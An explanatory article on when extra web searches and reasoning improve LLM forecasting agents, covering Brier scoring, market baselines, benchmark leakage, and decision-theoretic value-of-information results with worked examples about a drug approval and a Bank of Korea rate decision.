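# When Extra Research at Inference Time Fails to Improve an AI Agent's Forecasts and Decisions

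## What extra research is and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting agents are language models that can use tools such as web search and that return a probability for a future event, such as a central bank raising its rate or a film's opening box office exceeding a given figure. Extra research is any further work an agent does before committing to a probability, such as running another search, opening another page, writing out more reasoning, or starting the question again from scratch and averaging the answers. It takes money and time, but a forecaster who has done more research should forecast better. Often the extra work does improve the forecast, but sometimes it leaves the forecast unchanged or makes it worse.

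### One question and what an agent can spend on it

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight models on 287 questions, using only information from before July 1, 2026. One question asked if the Bank of Korea's July 16 meeting would end in a hold, leaving the base rate at 2.50%. Without tools, the models extrapolated from a long run of holds and gave another hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. With search, the agents found the rate committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and accelerating inflation, and all of them lowered that probability to 0.30 or less. The bank raised the rate to 2.75%, its first change after eight consecutive holds, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea raises policy rate by 25 bps to 2.75 pct* (2026).

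Wang and colleagues allowed each agent up to 100 tool calls per question, a tool call being one search or one page read. The agents used far fewer, and they differed a lot in how many. These are averages per question for four of the eight, with input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) counted again each time the agent takes another step:

| Model | Searches | Page reads | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
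| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 55,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.1 | 4.3 | 206,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.2 | 6.6 | 541,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.1 | 8.9 | 968,000 |

Agents also use reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. A setting called reasoning effort usually controls how much the model writes, but in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test on simulated worlds, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 10,000 to 15,000 reasoning tokens per call whatever the setting. Repeated runs multiply an agent's total usage. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) runs each question five times and combines the answers. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) runs each forecast four times, with a limit of 400 tool calls per run.

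Murphy includes the record of one such run, on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. The agent started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after one search showed that renaming attempts had a poor record. It then read that President Trump had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and it rose to 0.65. Six more steps of searching did not change the forecast. Then it learned that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update, and it submitted 0.28. The site did not make the change, so the final forecast was closer to the truth than it had been for most of the run, but further from it than after the first search. The run shows that an agent can use much of its research budget without changing its forecast. One outcome can't show which stopping point was wiser, since 0.05 may have been overconfident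 and lucky.

### New evidence and further thought

Searches and page reads can bring in new evidence, while reasoning tokens only let the agent think further about evidence it already has. Repeated runs can do both if they use live search, because each run may find different pages, but repeated runs over the same documents only add reasoning.

Further reasoning is enough for some tasks, such as mathematics problems, that contain all the information needed to solve them. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-luna solved 25% of the problems on a 2026 mathematics competition with no reasoning and 97% at the highest effort tested. Answering a question about the Bank of Korea also requires outside information.

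Two cases from *ForecastGym* show the difference. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions and had four models forecast from the recordings. One question asked whether the Panama Canal would see more than 225 transits in a week. Every model read that the canal's caps allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if there were exactly 226. Three of the models still gave yes a probability of 0.43 to 0.60, while traders gave it 0.06. More thought could have fixed that error. Another question asked whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 or less, but traders put the chance at 0.99, and the album sold 61,000. A forecaster could not have reached the right answer by thinking longer about those projections.

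When the models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public facts as to misreading. A language model that knew the outcomes made these attributions, so the ratio is a rough estimate.

The album case also illustrates the distinction between public and private information, which matters a great deal when markets are involved. Public information is available to anyone who looks it up, such as the Korean committee's vote, while private information is known only to some people, such as a committee member's own intentions. Sales trackers and streaming dashboards fall somewhere between the two. Some traders evidently watch them, but their data doesn't appear in the text that a web search returns, so it is effectively private to a search agent.

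Bayes' rule describes what a forecaster should do with new evidence. The probability held before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the probability held afterwards is the posterior. A signal is a piece of evidence whose appearance is more likely if the event will happen than if it will not, or the reverse. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(signal if yes) / P(signal if no)

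Suppose an agent gives a hold a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, and then learns of the split vote. If split votes come before 20% of holds and 60% of rises (invented numbers), the likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 1 and the posterior is 0.50. A second, independent signal of the same strength would lower it to 0.25. But if the next page only reports the same split vote, the posterior should stay at 0.50, and an agent that counts the vote twice would move to 0.25 without justification. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this calculation explicitly and merges or discards factors that share a cause, to avoid this double counting.

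### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average it over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The Bank of Korea did not hold, so the outcome was 0. A forecast of 0.83 scores 0.69, a forecast of 0.60 scores 0.36, and a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so any useful forecaster has to score below 0.25.

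Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes 0.75 and reports it, the expected score is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. Reporting 0.90 to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.21, which is worse. Any report other than 0.75 has a worse expected score, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

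Some papers use one of two variants of the Brier score. Wang et al. and Murphy both report a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant 0.5 gets 50 and higher is better. The best agent in the Bank of Korea test reached 58.4 over all 287 questions, a Brier score of about 0.173. *Forecast-Dojo* sums the squared error over every possible outcome, so an even guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, and some question sets are also harder than others.

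A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each bin. Forecasters of similar accuracy can differ in calibration. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 came within one Brier Index point of GPT-6 Astra, but its average gap was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra.

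A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, however, without knowing anything about the individual questions. Of the 287 questions, 62% resolved yes, so answering 0.62 every time would have given perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.236. Such a forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies a standard decomposition to prediction markets, in which the Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus a term for how evenly the outcomes divide. Tao and colleagues found that the average of their four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. New evidence about a particular question should mainly affect resolution.

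### The market price as a yardstick

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. People read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%, because anyone who believes the chance is 40% expects the contract to pay 40 cents on average and has reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while anyone who believes it is 20% has reason to sell. This reading is approximate, because buying and selling prices differ, exchanges charge fees, and a price need not equal the average trader's belief.

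Researchers use the price as a yardstick because it is a forecast of the same question made at the same moment, so a run of hard questions hurts both sides. The usual measure is the Brier skill score, which Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, define as

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A skill score above zero means the forecaster beat the market. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra had a Brier score of 0.217 and the market had 0.176, which gives a skill score of −0.23. The ratio exaggerates small gaps on questions that are nearly settled. If the market price is 0.95, the forecaster says 0.90 and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.0025 and the forecaster's is 0.01. The skill score is then −3, although hardly anyone would care about the difference between the forecasts.

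Most experimenters hide the market price from the agent. Every model tested in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) moved to the crowd's probability when it could see the price, but none reliably beat it, so a test that shows the price mostly measures copying. Market prices also vary in quality as a benchmark. Among the Polymarket questions that Wang and colleagues used, the median contract had about $10,400 of trading over its whole life, and one had $732. How far a price can be trusted depends on who trades and why.

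### Better forecasts and better decisions

A forecast can improve without changing what anyone does. For example, a Korean firm might plan to fix the interest rate on its loan if it thinks a rise is more likely than not. If rates do rise, research that moved its probability of a hold from 0.83 to 0.60 would cut its Brier score from 0.69 to 0.36, but the firm still wouldn't fix its rate. Research that moved the probability from 0.55 to 0.45 would cut the score by only 0.10, but the firm would fix its rate. The value of information is the expected gain from seeing a signal, before subtracting its cost. It can be positive when measured in Brier score and zero when measured in money.

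Traders face a stricter version of this, since a forecast earns money only where it differs from the price in the right direction and by more than the cost of trading. Tao and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash see the quotes and trade. Its Brier score improved by 0.018, but its trades made no significant profit. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that profit is also a noisier measure than a score, because it mixes accuracy with the size and timing of bets and with appetite for risk. Xinhua cites a poll in which 66 of 100 fixed-income experts predicted the Korean rise. An agent that had lowered its probability of a hold to 0.30 was much better informed than one without tools, but perhaps no better informed than the bond market.

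### How researchers test forecasters

An ablation removes or changes one component of a system and measures the effect. For example, when Murphy switched off web search and left the rest of the agent unchanged, the agent's Brier Index fell by 4.6 points. Such a drop can be attributed to search only if everything else stays fixed.

A live test collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't be scored until the event resolves. A backtest scores forecasts of events that have already resolved, as in the Bank of Korea case. This gives results at once but can allow leakage, meaning that later information reaches the forecaster. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leakage through the inputs, such as a web page updated after the event, from leakage through the model's training data.

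Date filters on search engines do not reliably prevent leakage. Tao and colleagues reran their searches on 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with the filters on. Results from one service, Exa, nearly stated the answer for 92% of the questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got a Brier score of 0.080 when it read them. The same model scored 0.224 when it read what the main search service had returned for the same queries while the questions were still open. Leakage is a particular problem for studies of extra research, because each further search is another chance to find the answer, so the agent that searches most will look best.

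The Bank of Korea result holds when this problem is ruled out. Wang and colleagues also ran every agent on an archive of pages captured before July 1, which cannot contain the decision, and again no agent gave a hold a probability above 0.30. Tao and colleagues avoid the problem by storing search results while questions are open and replaying them to models later.

### Theory, experiments and observation

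Evidence on when extra research is worthwhile comes from theory, controlled experiments, and observation of markets and live forecasters. Theory can prove that a gain is impossible or bound its size, but only if the forecaster and the market satisfy its assumptions, and language models often fail to update as Bayes' rule prescribes. Experiments can show that a change in research caused a change in score, but most are backtests that hide the market price, which someone deciding whether to run another search can usually see. Markets and tournaments have real stakes and no leakage, but their forecasters choose how much research to do.

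Even in experiments, a correlation between how much a model researches and how well it forecasts may not show the effect of more research. Across the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that read more pages gained more from retrieval (rank correlation 0.83), but models that read more also differ in other ways. By contrast, Lee and colleagues grouped Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts by number of searches and found that it beat the market when it made four to seven searches (skill score +0.109) and lost to it when it made 13 or more (−0.115). Claude may have kept searching when the question was hard, a possibility that Lee and colleagues raise, so this result doesn't show what one more search would have done either.

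## What information is worth to a single forecaster

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can calculate the expected benefit of one more search before doing it. The forecaster needs to know the current probability of the event, how likely each possible finding is if the event will happen and if it won't, and what the forecast will be used for.

Suppose a forecaster gives a regulator a 0.30 chance of approving a new drug this year. A trade journal sometimes reports that the reviewers are satisfied. It does so in 80% of cases that end in approval and 20% of cases that don't. One search will show whether it has printed such a report for this drug.

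The search finds a report with probability 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the posterior is then 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63. It finds none with probability 0.62, and the posterior is then 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10. A forecaster who believes and states a probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.210 at the prior of 0.30. The search lowers the expected score to 0.38 × 0.2327 + 0.62 × 0.0874 = 0.143.

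The forecaster could then search a second journal with the same track record as the first but its own sources, so the two journals' errors are independent. With probability 0.22 both journals carry a report, and the forecast rises to 0.87. With probability 0.46 neither does, and the forecast falls to 0.03. With probability 0.32 only one does, and the forecast returns to 0.30. The second search lowers the expected Brier score by 0.039, to 0.103, whereas the first lowered it by 0.067.

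These gains are averages, and even with perfect updating, the first search makes the score worse one time in five. If the report appears and the regulator refuses, the score goes from 0.09 to 0.40. If no report appears and the regulator approves, it goes from 0.49 to 0.82. The gain varies so much between questions that a test would need about 43 questions like this one before the average gain was twice its standard error. The second journal's smaller gain would be harder to detect.

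### Why the Brier gain equals the variance of the posterior

Write p for the prior and q for the posterior, which the forecaster does not know before searching. The possible posteriors must average to the prior. Here, 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30. A forecaster who expected research to raise the probability on average should have raised it already. Because the average of q is p, most of the terms cancel:

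expected gain = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p² = Var(q)

So the expected Brier gain from a search is the variance of the posterior, which is the expected squared change in the forecast. In the example, that is 0.38 × 0.332² + 0.62 × 0.203² = 0.067.

Knowing the outcome for certain would cut the expected score to zero, so research can improve it by at most p(1 − p). That limit is 0.21 at a forecast of 0.30 and less than 0.05 at a forecast of 0.95.

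The Brier gain shrinks faster than the evidence weakens. Suppose the journal printed its report before 55% of approvals and 45% of refusals. The gap between the two rates would be one sixth as large as before, but the Brier gain would be 0.0018, about one thirty-eighth of the earlier 0.067. An agent would need a lot of evidence this weak to match one good source.

The logarithmic score leads to a similar result. It charges the forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. An honest forecaster therefore expects to pay the entropy of the forecast:

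H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 at certainty to 1 at a forecast of 0.5. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, describes mutual information as the expected reduction in the entropy of one variable from observing another. This quantity equals the expected gain in log score. In the example, entropy is 0.88 bits before any search. The first journal removes 0.24 bits on average, and the second removes another 0.16.

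### A decision that needs more than one report

As with the Korean firm's loan, a better forecast is worth money only if it changes a decision. A distributor can order stock of the drug before the regulator rules. The order gains $3,000 if the drug is approved and loses $7,000 if it is not. If p is the probability of approval, the expected payoff in thousands of dollars is 3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7, so the distributor should order only if p is above 0.70.

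*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes three measures that decision analysts use for what a signal is worth to a single decision-maker. Schlaifer used the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected gain in utility, and Howard, in the 1960s, used the most that the decision-maker should pay to see the signal. The three measures agree for someone who values every dollar equally.

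One journal is worth nothing to the distributor, because it can raise the forecast to at most 0.63, and the distributor would still not order. Two journals are worth 0.38, or $380, because 22% of the time two reports raise the forecast to 0.87 and make the order worth 1.73 on average. Perfect information would be worth 0.30 × 3 = 0.90.

| Journals checked | Expected Brier score | Worth to the distributor |
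| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.60 |

Each journal improves the Brier score by less than the one before, but the gains in the distributor's column are much less regular. A third journal adds only 0.04, because two reports out of three leave the forecast at 0.63, which is too low to order. The third journal therefore helps only by cancelling an order that two reports would have triggered. A fourth adds 0.18, because three reports out of four are enough to order.

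A common rule of thumb is to stop researching when the next result could not change the decision. A distributor who followed this rule would never check the first journal and would miss the $380.

### Why small amounts of information can be worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general version of this result in 1984, which *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates. If there are finitely many states of the world and finitely many signals, the information improves smoothly from none at all, and the best action changes continuously as it does, then the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. So if information is ever worth anything, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range.

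This happens because each action is best over a range of probabilities. "Don't order" is best from 0 to 0.70, and a forecast of 0.30 is well inside that range, so evidence that moves it only slightly doesn't change the decision. As a result, buyers of information do not buy small quantities. If the distributor had to choose the number of journals in advance, it should buy none at $200 each and two at $180 each.

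The result depends on the starting forecast. At exactly 0.70 the distributor is indifferent, so any evidence will decide the choice. Even the weak journal, with its rates of 55% and 45%, is worth 0.21 at that forecast, though it is worth nothing at 0.30.

The value of information also depends on the kind of evidence. Imagine that the regulator posts a final label for the drug early in 20% of approvals and never before a refusal. Checking for the label finds it only 6% of the time, but finding it makes approval certain. The check improves the expected Brier score by 0.031, less than half as much as the journal. Yet it is worth 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 to the distributor, while the journal is worth nothing. If the regulator posted labels half as often, the check would still be worth 0.09, so even a small chance of finding a label is worth something. Chade and Schlee's analysis shows why the theorem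 does not apply here. Finding a label moves the forecast to 1 however rare labels are, so the posterior does not change smoothly as the information shrinks to nothing.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) proves a theorem in the opposite direction. It measures the quantity of information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, for example by the expected fall in entropy. If the decision-maker gets the most useful signal of each size, returns diminish from the start, and even a small amount of information has value. If the decision-maker gets the least useful signal of each size, small amounts are almost always worthless.

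A forecasting agent falls between these two cases because it chooses its queries but not what others have published. An agent that works for a decision-maker should look for evidence that could settle the question before it collects evidence that only weakly favors one answer. But an agent judged on its Brier score would do better with the journal.

Chade and Schlee doubt that diminishing returns to information can be guaranteed in general. In one of their examples, the value of a sample grows at an increasing rate however large the sample gets. They also cite Moscarini and Smith's result that the marginal value of independent observations eventually falls, though it may rise first.

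### Free information, correctly used, cannot hurt

The case for doing more research rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

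Someone who decides without looking has to pick one act for every possible finding. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each finding, and can still pick the same act every time. Weighting each finding by its probability gives

Σ over findings [best payoff for that finding] ≥ best over acts [Σ over findings of that act's payoff]

so looking first is at least as good. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to tax policy: if a government wants people's total income after tax to be as high as possible, choosing a separate tax regime for each state will do at least as well as choosing a single regime for the whole country. As Torsell notes, the two sides are equal only if the same act is best after every finding, which is the distributor's position with one journal.

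Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment, or source of information, more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker achieve every result achievable with the other, whatever the decision. A source is less informative if someone could produce its signals by adding noise to the other source's signals. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that these two conditions are equivalent for experiments with any number of possible outcomes. The more informative source also spreads the posteriors out further, so its expected Brier score can never be worse.

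For example, suppose a newsletter summarises the trade journal and gets it wrong one time in ten, at random. The newsletter alone improves the expected Brier score by 0.042, compared with 0.067 for the journal. A forecaster who has already read the journal gains nothing from the newsletter, and would count the same evidence twice by treating it as an independent source.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of sources unranked. It can't rank the journal against the early label, because the journal is better for the Brier score but the label is better for the distributor. So a test that finds one search tool better than another on Brier score doesn't settle which tool a particular decision-maker should use. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes weaker orderings that can rank more pairs, but for a narrower set of decisions.

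### How the theorem's assumptions fail

Good's proof is valid, so if more research lowers a forecaster's expected payoff, at least one of its assumptions must be false.

The information has to be free. Ahmed and Salow point out that this means getting it must take no time and forfeit no opportunities, as well as cost no money. Every search takes a forecasting agent some time or money, and the market price may move before a trader's agent finishes.

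The research must not change the facts the decision depends on. If the distributor phones the manufacturer to ask about the drug's prospects, the manufacturer may realize that the distributor is eager to buy and raise its price. Asking people questions often causes problems like this, but reading a journal usually does not.

Forecasters also need to know what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is an unmarked clock face with one hand, which can point in 60 directions. Someone glancing at it can tell where the hand points only to within one place either side. They are offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the hand is on an odd number and the other paying $1 if it is on an even number. Before looking, the sensible choice is to refuse both, because each has a one-half chance of winning. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of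 these are even, so the bet on even seems to have a two-thirds chance of winning and looks worth buying, but it loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so someone who looks always loses 60 cents.

The obvious objection is that anyone left with exactly 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that a person who cannot see exactly where the hand is also cannot tell exactly which possibilities the glance has ruled out. Philosophers disagree about this, and the example has little to do with most forecasting. A similar problem arises in practice when a search returns nothing, which may mean that the journal printed no report or that the search engine missed it. Suppose the engine finds an existing report only half the time. An empty result should then lower the forecast from 0.30 to 0.22. A forecaster who treats it as proof that there was no report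 and drops to 0.10 loses about half of the search's Brier gain.

That forecaster misjudges how reliable the search is, and larger mistakes of this kind can make research harmful. Good's theorem guarantees a gain as calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the journal prints its report before 60% of refusals but the forecaster believes the figure is 20%, the search raises the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.252, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

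The last assumption is that the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the distributor overreacts to the one report and estimates the probability at 0.75 instead of 0.63. The distributor then places an order with an expected loss of 0.68. This happens 38% of the time, so access to the journal leads to an average loss of 0.26. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, observes that overreaction can make the loss from information arbitrarily large if the stakes of the decision are high enough.

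Underreaction is a milder problem. Someone who always moves too little from the prior can never do worse with some information than with none, but can do worse with more information than with less. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, the prior is 0.50, and an action gains 20 if an event happens and loses 30 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking when the probability is above 0.60. The agent always moves half as far as it should. One signal leads to correct posteriors of 0 or 0.75. On good news the agent moves to 0.625 and acts, and it earns 5 on average. A finer signal splits the good news into correct posteriors of 0.625 and 0.875. On the weaker good news the agent moves only to 0.5625 and doesn't act, so its average earnings fall to 4.58.

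Whitmeyer proves that this problem is general. Among updating rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever the source of the evidence, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts in any decision and always helps in some. Language models often do not update as Bayes' rule requires, so Good's theorem does not guarantee that more searching will help them.

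### When to stop a costly search

A forecaster who pays for each search must decide how many to buy. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) solves this problem for shoppers. In its example, half of all sellers ask $2 for an item and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50, and the expected lowest price falls to $2.25 after two visits, $2.125 after three and $2.0625 after four. Each extra visit saves half as much as the previous one, and the buyer should continue until the next visit would cost more than it saves. If a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should make three. A buyer who wants two of the item should make four, since each extra visit then saves twice as much. Research is worth more when the stakes are higher or the sources differ more.

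Stigler's buyer fixes the number of visits in advance, which wastes money. In what McMillan and Rothschild call the classical search problem, the searcher pays for one draw at a time and decides after each whether to continue. Such a buyer stops at the first $2 price, which takes two visits on average. The total cost, including visits, averages $2.20, compared with about $2.43 for three visits planned in advance.

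Someone weighing evidence can make the same improvement. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test of this kind during the Second World War, and *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes it. After each observation, the tester calculates how much more likely the evidence so far is under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when that ratio crosses either of two fixed bounds. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

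In the drug example, each report multiplies the odds of approval by four and each missing report divides them by four. Suppose the distributor can check many independent journals one at a time, ordering once the forecast reaches 0.87 and giving up once it falls to 0.10. This takes 1.64 journals on average and is worth about $450 before the cost of the journals. Checking exactly two is worth only about $380. The sequential plan is worthwhile if a journal costs less than about $275, while buying two in advance is worthwhile only below $190.

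A sequential searcher also searches longest when the evidence conflicts, since a report followed by a missing report returns the forecast to 0.30. Long searches should therefore go with hard questions even if the agent behaves perfectly, which could explain the pattern Lee and colleagues found in Claude's searches.

Sources also differ in cost and in what they might contain, which raises the problem of order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and its own range of possible prizes. The searcher can open as many as they like but keeps only the best prize. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price. This is the prize that someone would need to have in hand already to be indifferent about opening the box. If there is no delay, it is the value z at which

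opening fee = expected amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting zero when it falls short

The best strategy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation price until the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining box.

This rule sometimes favours starting with an option that will probably fail. In Weitzman's example, a firm can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes longer, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But the firm should research omega first, because a success would make alpha unnecessary. The expected value is 56.3 if it starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha. When all the boxes might contain the same prize, the rule is to start with the highest chance of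 success per dollar. An agent looking for one document that settles a question should therefore try a one-cent database with a 10% chance of containing it before a ten-cent report with a 50% chance.

Evidence does not fit this model exactly, because a forecaster combines findings instead of keeping only the best one, and sources often overlap, while Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent. Weitzman lists correlated boxes among the model's omissions and warns that the rule "does not readily generalize." The model also requires the searcher to open a box before taking what is in it, but an agent that answers from what it already believes, without checking, is taking a box unopened. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that requirement and finds that both the order of search and the stopping point can change.

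### When attention is the cost

Many pages cost almost nothing to fetch, but someone still has to absorb them. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models a decision-maker whose actions can depend on observations only through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. According to *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026), Sims wanted to explain why economic variables respond slowly to news, and later work by Matějka and McKay and by Caplin, Dean and Leahy extended the theory to choices among a few separate options.

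In the most common version, the decision-maker can choose any signal at all and pays a fixed price for each bit of mutual information between the signal and the outcome. The distributor can then compare sources by what they are worth per bit:

| Source | Bits | Worth to the distributor | Worth per bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One journal | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Two journals | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
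| Perfect information | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Early label | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

No source can be worth more than about 1.80 per bit. If attention costs more than that, the distributor should ignore all news about the drug, even news that is free to obtain. If attention costs slightly less, the best signal is one that rarely appears but raises the forecast to about 0.95 when it does. The early label does well in the table because it is close to this ideal.

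A language model uses compute on every token it reads, whether or not the token adds anything new, so a long page that repeats earlier pages takes as much compute as an equally long page with a decisive fact. Rational inattention assigns no cost to repetition, so it probably understates the cost of extra research for an agent, especially one that reads hundreds of thousands of tokens per question.

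### When one more search cannot pay

Whether one more journal is worth checking depends on the current forecast. These are the gains from one further independent journal, before its cost:

| Current forecast | Worth to the distributor | Gain in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.067 |
| 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.005 |

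A single search is not worthwhile for the distributor if no possible finding would move the forecast across 0.70. Since one journal can multiply or divide the odds by four, this rules out a single search when the forecast is below 0.37 or above 0.90. If the distributor is willing to check two journals, searching might be worthwhile for forecasts between 0.13 and 0.97. An agent should therefore ask whether any sequence of searches within its budget could change the decision, not only whether the next one could.

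Inside that range, a search is still not worth running if it costs more than the figure in the table plus the value of being able to search again. No search or series of searches can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 0.90 when the forecast is 0.30 but only 0.35 when it is 0.95. At 0.95, the distributor will order anyway, so perfect information would only avoid a loss of 7 in the 5% of cases where the regulator refuses.

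A forecaster judged on Brier score has no such threshold. Any new evidence improves its expected score, so a search is wasted only if it finds something the forecaster already knows, such as a copy of a report it has read, or if the gain is too small to justify the search. The gain from the journal is about a fifteenth as large at a forecast of 0.95 as at 0.30.

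## What more reasoning can add without new evidence

After an agent finishes searching, it can still think longer about the pages it has read, or answer several times and average the results, but neither adds new facts about the event.

Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, illustrate the limit of reasoning without new evidence with a pupil who works out (−2)² and answers −4. The pupil may have squared the 2 and put the minus sign back afterwards, multiplied −2 by the exponent, or known the rule and slipped. If a tutor gives each of the two mistakes a 40% chance and a slip 20%, the tutor's best diagnosis will be wrong 60% of the time, however long the tutor thinks. Asking the pupil to work out (−3)² would help, because the sign mistake gives −9, multiplying gives −6 and the correct method gives 9. Asking for (−2)³ would help less, because the sign mistake and the correct method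 both give −8.

### The data processing inequality

The tutor's problem is a case of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the outcome and R the reasoning that a model writes. Let E be everything the model has to go on: the question, the pages it has read, and whatever training stored in its weights (the numbers that define the model). The model produces R from E and from random choices between words, and those random choices have nothing to do with the outcome. It follows that

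I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; E)

where I is mutual information. The proof splits the information in E and R together in two ways:

I(Y; E, R) = I(Y; E) + I(Y; R | E) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; E | R)

I(Y; R | E) measures how much someone with all the evidence and unlimited time to think would learn about Y from the reasoning. It is zero because R depends only on E and chance. Since I(Y; E | R) can't be negative, I(Y; R) can't exceed I(Y; E).

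In the drug example, a forecaster who has checked two journals has an expected Brier score of 0.103 if it uses what it found perfectly. Further thought can't lower that score, but checking a third journal would lower it to 0.076.

The theorem applies only while the evidence stays fixed. If an agent runs a search halfway through its reasoning, E grows and so does the limit. The theorem also doesn't imply that long reasoning is harmful, a point Xu and Yu make about their own version.

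### Why thinking can still help

The inequality describes what an ideal reasoner could learn, but real forecasters have limited time and computing power and have not drawn every conclusion their evidence supports.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. But a reader without that power can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text and a lot from the plain text. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any information in the ordinary sense.

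They turn this into a definition. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a forecaster is able to use. Then

usable information = lowest expected log score without the evidence − lowest expected log score with it

where the forecaster may pick any method in V to reach each minimum. If V includes every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the evidence can increase usable information, which the data processing inequality forbids for mutual information.

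For example, the two journals together contain 0.40 bits about the drug's approval. A forecaster who has read both but can use only one has 0.24 usable bits. Working out how to combine the reports makes the other 0.16 bits usable without another search.

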